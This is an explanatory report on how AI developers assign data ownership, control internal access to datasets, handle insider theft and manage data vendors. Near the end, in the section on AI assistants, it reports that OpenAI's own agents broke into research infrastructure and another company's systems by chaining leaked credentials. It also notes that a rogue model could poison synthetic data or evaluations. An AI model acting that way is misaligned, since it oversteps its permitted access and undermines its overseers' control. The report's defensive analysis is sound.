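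NIST is less clear about stewards. Its glossary entry for *information steward* repeats the definition of an owner almost word for word, while a note under "information owner" says the two terms are "not identical" without explaining the difference. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a guide for federal agencies, treats "information owner or steward" as a single role. The glossary collects terms from many publications, and NIST's *Glossary* page cautions against treating them as "official" or "preferred" definitions. The University of North Texas System's *Information Ownership Guide* makes a more useful distinction, defining a steward as someone to whom the owner has transferred authority in writing. The steward can then approve requests while the owner is away, and anyone can check how much authority the owner transferred.

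The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO/IEC, 2022) requires an inventory of information and associated assets, "including owners". According to O'Reilly's *Risk Assessment for Asset Owners*, a footnote in an earlier edition defined the owner as whoever has approved management responsibility for the asset, without implying legal ownership. Calder and Watkins (2024) still interpret the term that way in *IT Governance*, a handbook on the standard. The owner can be a person or a department, although O'Reilly's book warns that giving ownership to part of an organisation can be ineffective. A question sent to a whole department may go unanswered because nobody feels responsible for it. The standard's organisational controls don't mention stewards or custodians.

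Definitions differ most over the custodian. *Data Custodian*, from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), applies the term to anyone in "physical or logical possession" of data for its owners, who protects it and runs general controls such as backups. The UK government's AI security code applies it to those who control data permissions and integrity, and includes those who set the policies for using the data. Under the code, custodians must ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data, and developers should verify that the system includes the controls the custodian specified. A custodian under the UK code therefore does most of what NIST expects of an owner. This usage may spread, as ETSI's European standard on AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed the UK code. AI News reports that the standard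 also requires organisations to involve data custodians when they retire or transfer a model.

If a British developer and a Virginian hosting company sign a contract saying that "the data custodian" approves access, each may think that the job is its own, or that it belongs to the other. They would do better to list the decisions and name who makes each one. The four roles are distinct only if "custodian" has Virginia's meaning, someone who keeps data under somebody else's instructions.

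### Deciding about data and keeping it

The main reason to separate the roles is that they need different knowledge. A storage engineer knows whether a server encrypts its disks, but it probably takes a medical specialist, who may know nothing about the server, to judge whether a doctor's note would identify a patient. The Washington State Department of Corrections' *Data Owner* accordingly doesn't count people who maintain IT systems or act as custodians among the usual owners.

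Separating the owner and custodian roles prevents the person who runs the storage from approving their own access requests. ISO/IEC 27001 has a control that requires organisations to separate conflicting duties. Separation also makes abuse easier to detect, because an auditor can compare the owner's list of approvals with the custodian's list of permissions and ask about anyone who has permission without approval.

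A data owner who heads a research team wants a better model, so she has a reason to approve access generously. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) lists, by role, the checks that US federal agencies add above the owner. A privacy official reviews and approves the security category of any system that handles personal information. A senior "authorizing official" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can't delegate that decision. Brunel University's *Information Asset Owners Handbook* (2019) sets out a similar chain for the British university's own data. Each asset owner reports to a senior information risk owner, who reports to the executive board. An AI developer could reasonably add similar checks for Restricted data and leave decisions about other data to its owners.

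A team of three can't always assign a different person to each role. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Custodian Policy Term Definition* lets the owner or user of a small application keep custodial responsibilities. That seems fine for a dataset whose leak would do limited harm. But for patient records, it would remove the comparison between approvals and permissions that justifies separating the roles.

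### Controllers, processors and legal title

The GDPR's controller and processor correspond only loosely to an owner and a custodian, because controllers and processors are normally whole organisations. An employee who decides how to use customer chats makes that decision for the company, so the company is the controller.

A company can appoint anyone it likes as a data owner, but whether it is a controller or a processor under the GDPR depends on who actually decides why and how to use the data. A labelling firm that keeps copies of a client's chats to train its own product becomes a controller for that use, regardless of the role named in its contract. These legal roles exist only for personal data, whereas other datasets, such as a set of chemistry problems, need owners too. A processor may also do much more than keep data. The labelling firm's workers read and annotate it, which makes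 them users in the internal scheme.

Naming an employee as data owner gives them no legal rights over the data. Nobody usually owns facts as such, but companies hold particular rights over data, such as copyright in a text, a licence from the copyright holder, or trade-secret protection. A developer that "buys" a dataset often gets only a licence.

Different parties can hold these roles for one dataset. With a set of medical conversations, for example, the vendor may hold the copyright, while the developer is the controller and its head of health data is the owner. A quality specialist may be the steward, a cloud company may be both custodian and processor, and the users may be a few researchers. The patients hold none of these roles, but the law gives them rights against the companies that do.

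### Buying a set of medical conversations

Suppose a vendor offers a developer 20,000 conversations between European doctors and their patients, for use in post-training. The vendor has replaced names with codes, and the clinics hold the list that matches codes to people. Some patients may still be identifiable, so the developer treats the set as personal health data. The vendor gathered the conversations for its own business, so it is a controller. The developer also becomes a controller when it decides to train a model on them.

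The developer should name an owner before the purchase, so that someone responsible for the files has the chance to refuse them. Here the owner is the head of health data. She asks the privacy office whether both companies have a legal ground for using health information (probably the patients' explicit consent to this particular use) and asks an executive to accept the remaining risk. The steward reads a sample and records the vendor's terms and the wording of the consent.

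The owner classifies the dataset as Restricted, the level for patient notes. When a researcher requests access, the owner checks the stated task and approves access for a fixed period. The custodian grants access and revokes it when the period ends. In NIST's crosswalk, owners likewise approve access based on need, and a separate provider implements the controls the owners define. The custodian's systems log every access, but the security team keeps a second copy of the log because it is meant to cover the custodian's own administrators too.

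Months later, a patient asks the developer to erase her conversation. The developer must normally reply within a month, through its privacy office. Nobody there can search for her name, because the clinic holds the list. The GDPR doesn't oblige the developer to gather more information just to identify her, but if she supplies her code, it must handle the request. The steward then finds every copy, the owner and the lawyers check whether a legal exception applies, and if none does, the custodian deletes the text. If the patient goes to the vendor instead, the vendor must tell the developer about the erasure, unless this proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

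Finally, the cloud company notices that an unknown account has copied the files. As a processor it must tell the developer without undue delay, and the privacy office then has the usual 72 hours to report to the regulator. The custodian supplies the log, and the owner explains what the files contain. Leaked health data will often put people at high risk, and the developer must then inform the patients as well. It doesn't have their names, so it needs the clinics' help to reach them, or a public notice. When buying the data, the owner can have the vendor agree to pass such messages on.

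| Decision or task | Owner | Steward | Custodian | User | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the purchase | Decides | Checks a sample and the terms | Confirms that suitable storage exists | Explains the need | Privacy office advises; an executive accepts the risk |
| Set the classification | Decides | Records the reasons | Applies the matching controls | Follows the rules | Privacy office reviews |
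| Grant access | Approves each person and task | Approves routine requests, if authorised in writing | Opens and closes permissions | Requests access and states the task | Security team compares approvals with permissions |
| Keep the logs | Sets how long to keep them | Helps to interpret them | Records every access | Works only through the logged system | Security team keeps a second copy |
| Answer a deletion request | Decides on exceptions, with lawyers | Finds every copy | Deletes the text | Deletes any working copy | Privacy office replies to the patient |
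| Report a breach | Explains what the data contains | Identifies the affected records | Raises the alarm and supplies the logs | Reports anything suspicious | Privacy office tells the regulator and arranges notice to patients |

The table gives the owner a role in nearly every duty. This is deliberate, but it is also a weakness, because an owner with fifty datasets and a queue of requests will probably start approving them unread. Delegating routine requests to a steward in writing helps.

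### Datasets without an obvious owner

Ownership of the medical set was easier to assign in one respect, because somebody had asked for the data. Often an engineer runs a crawler for an experiment, other teams copy the result, and within a year half the research department depends on a corpus that nobody commissioned. The people who wrote the web pages can't act as owners, since they don't know the collection exists. Under the NSA sheet, whoever acquires data must secure it against insiders and outside attackers from the moment it enters the organisation, so the engineer's team is responsible for protecting the corpus from the first day. That rule is a poor basis for deciding, two years later, whether the product team may use the corpus. A developer should transfer ownership to the head of pre-training data once a second team starts to use it. Throughout, the company is the controller of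 any personal data in the corpus, because collecting data counts as processing it.

If a developer combines 300 sources into a mixture and each source's owner can veto access, hardly anyone will get to use it. Even if each owner approves 99% of requests and decides independently, the chance that all 300 approve a given request is about 5% (0.99^300). It is better for each source's owner to set conditions once, when releasing the data to the mixture, and for a single owner of the mixture to decide on requests within those conditions. NIST's framework has a similar arrangement. One system may hold data from several owners, who tell the system's owner what protection their data needs and remain responsible for the rules on that data after sharing it.

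A mixture of datasets takes on the highest classification, the narrowest permitted use and the earliest deletion date of anything in it. The medical conversations alone would make the whole collection Restricted. Developers can avoid this by storing a recipe that names the sources and their proportions, instead of a file of the mixed data, and having the training program read from each source as it runs. The program has access to every source, but a researcher who wants to read the web text needs no permission for the medical text.

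Suppose next that a researcher has a model write 50,000 new dialogues in the style of the medical set. US courts have refused copyright to works with no human author, so perhaps nobody holds legal title to the dialogues. They still need a data owner, and the researcher who started the job is the natural candidate until someone more senior takes over. If an AI agent produced the data without a direct request, the company can still look for the person it was acting for, because NIST defines a system user as a person or a process acting on a person's behalf. The new owner shouldn't be able to lower the classification alone, because the dialogues may repeat details from real patients and the medical set's owner is better placed to check.

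When a dataset's owner leaves the company, the custodian continues to protect the data. ISO/IEC 27001 requires departing staff to return the organisation's assets, such as laptops and files, but this doesn't give anyone else the authority to approve access requests or order deletion. New users will complain that they can't get access. The greater security problem is that old users keep theirs, which nobody is likely to complain about.

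If a department owned the data, ownership would continue after an employee left, but again no particular person would be accountable. Attaching the role to a post, such as "head of health data", mostly avoids both problems, with the post-holder's manager as owner while the post is vacant. For Restricted data, the custodian could also have standing instructions to suspend all access if nobody has accepted ownership within, say, 30 days. The custodian shouldn't delete anything without instructions, because a court or regulator may require the company to keep the data, and the custodian probably wouldn't know.

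### Research data and the inventory

These repairs all assume that the company can identify the dataset in question. Owner and custodian roles were developed for data such as payroll files and patient records, which are separate from one another, change in known ways and appear in an inventory. Research data often lacks all of these features. A researcher may filter a corpus, merge it with two others and discard most of the result in a single day. The same web page can appear in several collections under different terms. On this view, naming an owner for "the corpus" gives false assurance because the corpus has no fixed contents.

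There is some evidence for the objection. SecAware blog's *What are "information assets"?* (2022), by a security practitioner, describes years of dispute in the committee behind the ISO standards over what an "information asset" is, which ended in "a fragile ceasefire". Yet under the accompanying guidance, inventories of these assets should be accurate, up to date and consistent with one another. The blog is one person's account, and companies gain certificates despite the vague term, so it is better evidence that the standards rest on a weak definition than that they fail in practice. The image collection CommonPool is stronger evidence of instability, because its contents vary with the date of download. Under University of North Texas rules, anyone who obtains information for a task is a custodian of it. This adds only a few custodians in a university office, but in a laboratory where everybody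 makes copies, the number grows with every experiment, and no owner could supervise them all.

The usual solution is to have software keep the inventory. Each processing job writes a lineage record stating which earlier datasets a new dataset came from and which program made it, so nobody has to fill in a form. To handle datasets that keep changing, each version counts as a new asset with fixed contents. The NSA sheet also advises storing altered data as a new entry with its changes documented. Whoever started the job is the default owner until another person accepts the role. When the medical dataset's owner shortens its retention period, the company can use the lineage records to find every dataset that contains it.

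This answers the objection for data that stays on systems where every job leaves a record. It fails for copies on a laptop or a vendor's server, and for collections that predate the records. Lineage also becomes too coarse when a model rewrites the data. The 50,000 dialogues descend from all 20,000 conversations, so the records would link one patient's deletion request to every dialogue, although most contain none of her data. A default owner also may not know that she is the owner, and someone who started a routine program can't be expected to defend its output months later.

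Hardly any published evidence shows whether developers can keep a data inventory accurate. The UK code requires them to maintain an inventory and track versions of their data. Between 83% and 90% of respondents to the government's consultation supported each of the code's principles, but those figures measure only support. A developer could check its own records with little effort by picking thirty datasets at random from its storage, including ones missing from the inventory. For each dataset, it could ask whether the records name an owner, whether that person knows they own it, and whether they would approve everyone who now has access.

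## Who inside the company may open a dataset

A dataset owner reviewing the access list needs a test for who belongs on it. Security specialists have two, least privilege and need-to-know, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Least privilege limits an account to the actions its task requires, such as reading a file but not copying or deleting it. Need-to-know limits employees to the information their present work requires, whatever their rank or clearance. Governments apply this rule to state secrets, so even an official with the highest clearance shouldn't read a file out of curiosity.

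A company can follow the least-privilege rule and still break the need-to-know rule, or the reverse. A storage engineer who repairs damaged files may need permission to open all of them. Granting it is consistent with least privilege, but it also lets her read patient notes she has no need to know about. Encryption can solve this if it lets her move and restore files without reading them. Conversely, a researcher may have a good reason to read a set of conversations, but if his account can also delete them, it has more privilege than he needs.

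Least privilege is easier to check than need-to-know, because an administrator can remove a permission and see whether the job still runs. To judge need-to-know, somebody has to understand the work and decide whether it depends on reading the data. Often it doesn't, because a training program can process a whole corpus without the researcher seeing any of it.

### How a request becomes a permission

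Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a chatbot flatters people and asks to read 2,000 consumer conversations that the dataset's owner has classified as Restricted. A careful company would take her request through six steps.

1. The sign-in system checks her identity, for example with a password and a physical security key. This only establishes whose account it is, so an intruder who has taken over the account will pass too.
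2. Software applies a rule. Under a role-based rule, permissions belong to jobs, and everyone with the role "conversation researcher" can ask for this data. Under an attribute-based rule, the software looks up facts about the person, the data and the circumstances, such as whether she works on an approved project and whether she is using a company laptop.
3. The permission gets an end date, say 30 days away. Otherwise it lasts until somebody remembers to remove it, and nobody's work suffers if they forget.
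4. A second approver has to agree. The owner judges the purpose, and someone outside the researcher's reporting line confirms it. This protects against an owner who approves too readily, and against an intruder who has stolen the owner's account.
5. The storage system logs every file she opens, with the time. A log prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, so if she has approval for 2,000 conversations and opens 40,000, the security team should get an alert the same day.
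6. Every few months the owner reviews the list and removes people who no longer need access. Usage figures help here, because someone who has opened nothing for six months can probably do without.

Role-based rules are simple to audit but imprecise. Employees who change teams tend to keep their old roles, so after five years an engineer may be able to open more datasets than the head of research. Attribute-based rules adjust automatically when someone changes project, but only if the project records are correct. A company can combine the two by using roles to decide who may request access and attributes to decide who receives it.

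Emergencies need a separate procedure, because a security engineer investigating a break-in at night can't wait for two approvers. The system can let her in immediately, alert the dataset's owner, and require a review the next day of what she opened.

### Hiring, moving and leaving

Before hiring someone who will handle sensitive data, a company can confirm their identity and work history, look for conflicts of interest and, where the law allows, check for a criminal record. The EU code requires background checks for access to unreleased weights, and a developer could extend these checks to everyone who can open Restricted data.

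*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, sorts evidence about insider threats into means, motive and opportunity. Vetting and records of past security violations are evidence about motive, while logging, access controls and the number of people at each level of access are evidence about opportunity. The guide covers the misuse and theft of models, but the same categories work for datasets. It recommends that developers send this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing it could "provide a roadmap for malicious insiders".

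When an employee leaves, the company should close their accounts, revoke their access keys and change any shared passwords they hold the same day. It should also check the programs they set up, because a scheduled job may keep copying data under its author's permissions after the author has gone. Employees who move to another team should lose their old access in the same way, but companies can easily overlook this because the person still works there.

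### The Google conviction

Screening before hire would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he moved more than 14,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. They said he got around Google's monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into a note-taking app on his work laptop and exporting the notes.

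Ding used his own account and the access Google had given him, so an identity check would have let him through. Google's monitoring of what left the network was the control that failed. Google found out in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, an internal investigator then confronted him, and he said the files were evidence of the work he was doing. Google later cut off his access, but that couldn't recover files already in his personal cloud account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left.

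A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

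The documents in Ding's trial described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to build AI supercomputers. The trial tested how well a company must protect its secrets to get legal protection for them, though these documents weren't training or evaluation datasets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026) reports the defence's claims that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that some files had no confidentiality notice while a cartoon was labelled "Confidential". Ding's lawyer told the jury that "no one seemed to know what the system was," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

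The jury convicted the engineer despite the wide access. Fisher Phillips' *Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets gets guilty verdict*, a law firm's note, says the court considered Google's precautions reasonable, including a contract in which every employee promised to hold confidential information in "strict confidence". Wide access therefore doesn't automatically end trade-secret protection, but it may weaken a case. In MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), the defence says the jury left 97 of 112 alleged secrets unproven, although that count alone doesn't show why. The verdict should give developers little comfort, because it came more than three years after the first upload and couldn't make the documents secret again.

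### The arithmetic of exposure

Google's 160,000 readers raise the question of how much the length of an access list matters. Suppose each account has the same small chance *p* of leaking a dataset in a given year, and that one account's leak doesn't affect another's. The chance of at least one leak from *n* accounts is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each account has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a year, 2,000 accounts give an 86% chance of at least one leak that year, and 60 accounts give 6%. The 0.1% is an illustrative assumption. At that rate, Google's 160,000 accounts would produce about 160 leaks a year, so either its real rate is much lower or most leaks go unnoticed.

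A company can also reduce the expected loss by limiting how much of the dataset each person can open. If 2,000 people can each open only 3% of the records, the expected number of leaks is two a year, and each exposes 3% of the data. The expected loss is 6% of the dataset a year, the same as for 60 people with full access, but the chance of at least one leak in a year is still 86%. Dividing the data therefore suits a large corpus, where losing a small part does limited harm, but not patient notes, because each leaked note harms somebody.

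The calculation's weakest assumption is that the risk from each account is independent. Accounts share sign-in software, office networks and administrators, so one flaw can expose many of them together. In the extreme case, a leak can happen only through a single shared flaw. If that flaw has a 0.1% chance of being discovered each year, the yearly chance of a leak is also 0.1%, however many accounts have access, but the attacker gets all of them at once. People's behaviour is also linked, since a round of layoffs can anger a whole department and one dishonest employee may recruit a colleague.

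Attackers also choose their targets, so if only 60 accounts can open a valuable dataset, they will concentrate on those 60. If that raises each account's yearly chance of a leak from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one leak in a year rises from 6% to 45%. Short lists still help, especially against careless staff, but the remaining accounts need better protection than the accounts removed from the list.

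### Shared systems at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anybody who could open it could also see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (November 2026, carried by The Indian Express). The article reported complaints about this and other practices, based on five people familiar with them. The company also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. Some staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

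OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts can be true, because a company can restrict access to its most valuable projects and still leave hundreds of others open to everyone who writes code.

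The complaints were about code and research notes, and Reuters does not report that any dataset was exposed. But code that assembles a training corpus probably shows which sources go into it and how the company filters them, so someone who can read the code could learn a lot about a dataset without permission to open it.

Outsiders have twice exploited this kind of wide internal access at OpenAI. In 2023, a hacker took details about the company's GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, which is little reassurance if staff discuss unreleased models there. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees and reached internal systems, including the monorepo. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), the work took less than 72 hours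 and less than $3,000 of AI use, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. The researchers needed only some employees' accounts, so a long access list is dangerous even if everyone on it is honest.

The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic came through third-party business software that the company uses for sales and administration. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, first spent several days trying to break in directly and failed. Its AI agents then found the route through the business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models.

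Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, and that Cathedral didn't reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't confirm Cathedral's list of what it had found, so the claim about Slack messages rests on Cathedral's report. Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion looks, since Cathedral sells AI security services and Anthropic wants its customers to trust it.

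Some sensitive data was involved, since salaries and customers' contact details are personal data. According to Anthropic, no training corpus or user conversation was involved, and nothing public suggests that the agents opened evaluation sets. A developer should still assume that parts of its datasets end up in chat tools, because researchers who discuss an odd training example will often paste it into a message. Everyone with access to the channel can then read the example, and that is usually more people than have access to the dataset.

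Infobae argues that each AI laboratory is now two companies, one that builds models behind strong defences and one that pays salaries and holds meetings with the same software as any other business, and that intruders get in through the second. This fits the Anthropic case well but the OpenAI case less well, because Hacktron reached a code repository, which belongs to the model-building side. Inc. Russia reports that Alex Stamos, a security chief who reviewed Cathedral's findings, saw a gap in Anthropic's handling of outside software suppliers and thought the company could have done better. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It restored the affected services only after the suppliers had confirmed the repairs. Anthropic responded much faster than Google, but the agents had already had time to read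 a lot.

### AI assistants that can read everything their users can

Many companies now give staff an AI assistant that searches internal documents and answers questions about them. The assistant usually has the same permissions as the employee using it, so nobody formally gains access to anything new. But an employee who opened one file a minute for eight hours a day would need about eight years of working days to get through a million files. An assistant can search them all in minutes, and it can also connect facts from documents that no one person would have read together.

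Large, disorganized file systems used to give some protection, since a folder carelessly left open to all staff was fairly safe as long as nobody knew where it was. Security engineers have long warned against relying on obscurity, but companies did so anyway, often without noticing. Reuters reports that OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. A company that introduces an AI assistant should therefore first look for files that too many people can open. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI has models search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections.

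In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen who joined the company in July 2025, over an alleged attempt to record confidential meetings. According to the complaint described in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, staff found a recorder on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorised to enter. Investigators say he had used an internal productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with partners. Reuters, citing a court filing, reports that he used an AI tool meant for employees to find which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

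Prosecutors haven't proved these charges in court, and the authorities haven't established that a foreign government took part or received anything. The case concerns spoken conversations, and the complaint, as reported, doesn't allege that Alfozan took a dataset, but the searches are relevant to dataset access. If the allegations are true, an employee with no need to know executives' travel plans could get them by asking, because the company's permissions, or its tool, didn't limit him to what his work required.

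One remedy is to give the assistant its own permissions and let it open a file only if the employee may open it, the assistant may open it, and the current task requires it. Suppose an engineer can read 40 datasets and asks for help with a task that concerns two of them, one of which is Restricted. The assistant should get the Restricted dataset only after its owner has agreed that an AI system may read it, and the other automatically. The log should record the employee and the assistant separately, because opening a thousand files in a minute may be normal for an assistant but not for a person.

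If an AI assistant builds a search index from every document in the company, the index is itself a dataset and takes the level of the most sensitive document in it. The assistant shouldn't use what it remembers of one employee's work to answer another employee's questions. Its answers also need their own levels, because a summary of fifty Internal documents should be Confidential if it reveals a plan that none of them states.

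Assistants that can act raise a further problem because they can change data as well as read it. Delaney and colleagues note that internal AI models often have access to training infrastructure, evaluation systems and private code. They say a rogue employee or model could corrupt later models by poisoning synthetic data, practice tasks or evaluations, among other methods. An assistant that only answers questions about a dataset should never have permission to edit it.

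In Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*, the security executive Darren Guccione argues that any system with standing access and network reach is "functionally a privileged identity" and that companies should govern it as one. His firm, Keeper Security, sells products for managing such access, so he has a commercial interest in the view. It is still a sound starting point, and he made the argument after an incident that supports it. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's own agents got into the company's research infrastructure, and then into another company's systems, by combining several weaknesses, including credentials that had leaked online. Narrow permissions would limit what an agent can reach with its own credentials, but they don't help much if it can find others.

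### What developers say about access to data

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their access controls mostly in general terms, and more often for models than for data. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says it continues to invest in core security practices, including access controls, network isolation and monitoring. In its reply to Reuters, the company mentioned separate repositories with strict controls but did not say how many people can open them. Its earlier statement, *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), invites research proposals on preventing models from exposing private training data, but that work has little to do with which employees can read the data.

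Anthropic's safety framework is mainly about protecting model weights. Google said in 2024, after Ding's arrest, that it had "strict safeguards" against theft of its secrets, according to CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The later trial showed that outsiders can learn little from such a statement, since the copying evidently went on for a year while the safeguards were in place.

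Developers have a fair reason to say little about who can open their datasets, because a detailed description helps attackers. But a developer could help regulators without helping thieves much by stating how many people can open its Restricted datasets, the median duration of a permission, and the share of permissions it removed in its last review. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting the number of people at each access level, but for models rather than datasets, and only in confidence.

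Developers are also paying outsiders to look for weaknesses. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* quotes OpenAI's announcement of 3 November 2026 that Cathedral, the startup that had just broken into Anthropic, will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. OpenAI is also more than quadrupling its rewards for critical findings, with up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. Hired attackers are good at finding unsecured access but less useful for checking need-to-know, because they can't easily tell whether an employee with a valid permission should have it.

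### The case for open access inside the company

Many researchers would object to most of these controls, and they have a serious argument:

1. Researchers can't predict which data will matter to them, so they need to look around.
2. Each approval costs time, and a developer that loses time loses ground to its competitors.
3. Good researchers prefer to work where colleagues share what they know.
4. Safety work depends on reading the data that shaped a model.
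5. Restrictions add little protection, because a determined thief will get through anyway.
6. A developer should therefore open most of its datasets to all its researchers.

A researcher investigating strange behaviour in a model may find the cause in a dataset she had never heard of. A searchable catalogue partly solves this problem by listing each dataset, what it contains and whom to ask about it, but the descriptions leave out oddities that people discover only by reading the data. The catalogue would also contain trade secrets, so it should be classified as Confidential and open only to research staff.

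The time researchers lose to approvals depends on how the company handles them. If 500 researchers each make one request a week and wait half a day for an answer, doing no useful work meanwhile, the company loses 250 working days a week, a tenth of its research time. If software immediately approves 95% of the requests under a fixed rule, the loss falls to 12.5 days, or half a percent. Slow approval is therefore a good argument against having a person review every request, but a weak argument against having rules.

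Competition makes even small delays seem harmful. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". That may well describe how they behave, but it doesn't show that they are right to. A developer that moves fast but loses its secrets gives competitors the results of its research. Postponing security work also causes delays later. Reuters reports, citing one unnamed person, that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

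The premise that openness helps recruit researchers has some support. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a more open research culture, partly to attract employees and partly to encourage ideas. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss their methods freely. But those universities also restrict access to patient records, and few scientists refuse jobs over that. An open culture mainly requires that people can talk about ideas, which doesn't depend on reading users' conversations, so the premise supports open discussion better than open datasets. According to the same five people, some OpenAI employees are increasingly worried even about open discussion as AI grows more capable.

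Safety work is the best reason for wide access. A team investigating why a model deceives users may have to read the examples that taught it to, and the people who made those examples may not want anyone to look. If the owner of the data can refuse the request, need-to-know becomes a way to hide mistakes. This justifies strong access only for safety researchers, who could have standing permission to read post-training data and a right to appeal to someone above the owner when they need more. The safety team, in turn, has to keep held-out evaluation sets closed to the training team.

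The fifth premise is partly true. A need-to-know rule might not have stopped Ding from reading many of the documents he took, because he worked on software for Google's AI data centres. A shared flaw can also defeat any access list. But the premise is false for ordinary carelessness, since people can't leak what they can't open, and careless people probably far outnumber spies. Restrictions also help after an intruder gets in, as Hacktron and Cathedral illustrate, because the damage depends on how much the stolen accounts can reach.

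The argument therefore justifies wide access to Internal data, and fast, mostly automatic access to Confidential data for researchers with a stated project. It doesn't justify opening Restricted data, which few people need and whose loss could cause severe harm. A company can check whether its rules are too tight by measuring how long requests take, how many it refuses, and how many of the refused requests came from safety staff.

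## Data vendors and contract workers

Rules about which employees may open a dataset don't cover the contract workers who also handle it, many of whom have no contract with the developer.

### How an order becomes a task

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at reviewing commercial leases. Its researchers write a specification for 3,000 tasks, each with a sample lease, a question and a marking scheme, and send it to a data vendor. The vendor's project managers turn the specification into an instruction manual and give the project a code name. They recruit lawyers directly or through another company's platform. Each lawyer signs in from home and writes a few tasks, which other lawyers check. The vendor then delivers the finished set to the developer.

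Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers for this kind of work. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). TechInformed found in Mercor's help pages that its projects can run on Slack, Airtable and Notion, so a customer's instructions may also be stored on the servers of several software firms. Other arrangements add an intermediary, as when Meta found contract workers through Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI.

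| Party | What it usually sees | What it usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The specification and the finished tasks | Who the workers are, what computers they use, what the vendor writes for them |
| Vendor | Orders from several developers, every manual and task, workers' identity documents | How each developer uses the tasks in training |
| Subcontractor or platform | Workers' records and the projects it staffs | The rest of the order |
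| Worker | The manual, their own tasks, sometimes users' conversations | Other workers' tasks and often the customer's name |

A vendor works for competing developers at the same time, so it sees more than any one of them, and a single break-in can expose all of their plans. Workers see the least, often because vendors deliberately limit what they are told. Futurism, citing *New York Magazine*, reports that Mercor did not tell its experts whose AI they were training. This strict need-to-know practice limits what a careless worker can give away, but it also means that a worker can't tell whether a project conflicts with another job, or which developer to warn about a leak.

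A competitor would learn almost nothing from a single task, such as a question about a lease. The project manual lists the mistakes the model makes and what the developer considers a good answer, so it should have a higher classification than most of the tasks, but every worker on the project needs to read it.

### What a flow-down clause contains

The developer signs with the vendor, the vendor with the platform, and the platform with the worker, so the developer's terms apply to the worker only if each contract repeats them. A flow-down clause requires each supplier to include the customer's rules in its own contracts with staff and subcontractors. The GDPR requires such terms when a vendor processes personal data for a developer. For other data, the parties decide what to include.

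- Confidentiality. The vendor may not disclose the customer's information. The definition should include material that the vendor writes for the project, since a manual can reveal as much as the specification behind it.
- Permitted use. The vendor may use the data only for this customer's project, so it can't train its own product on the tasks or sell them again to a competitor.
- Subcontractor approval. The vendor must name any other company it wants to involve, and the developer can refuse. Without this term, the developer may not know how long the chain is.
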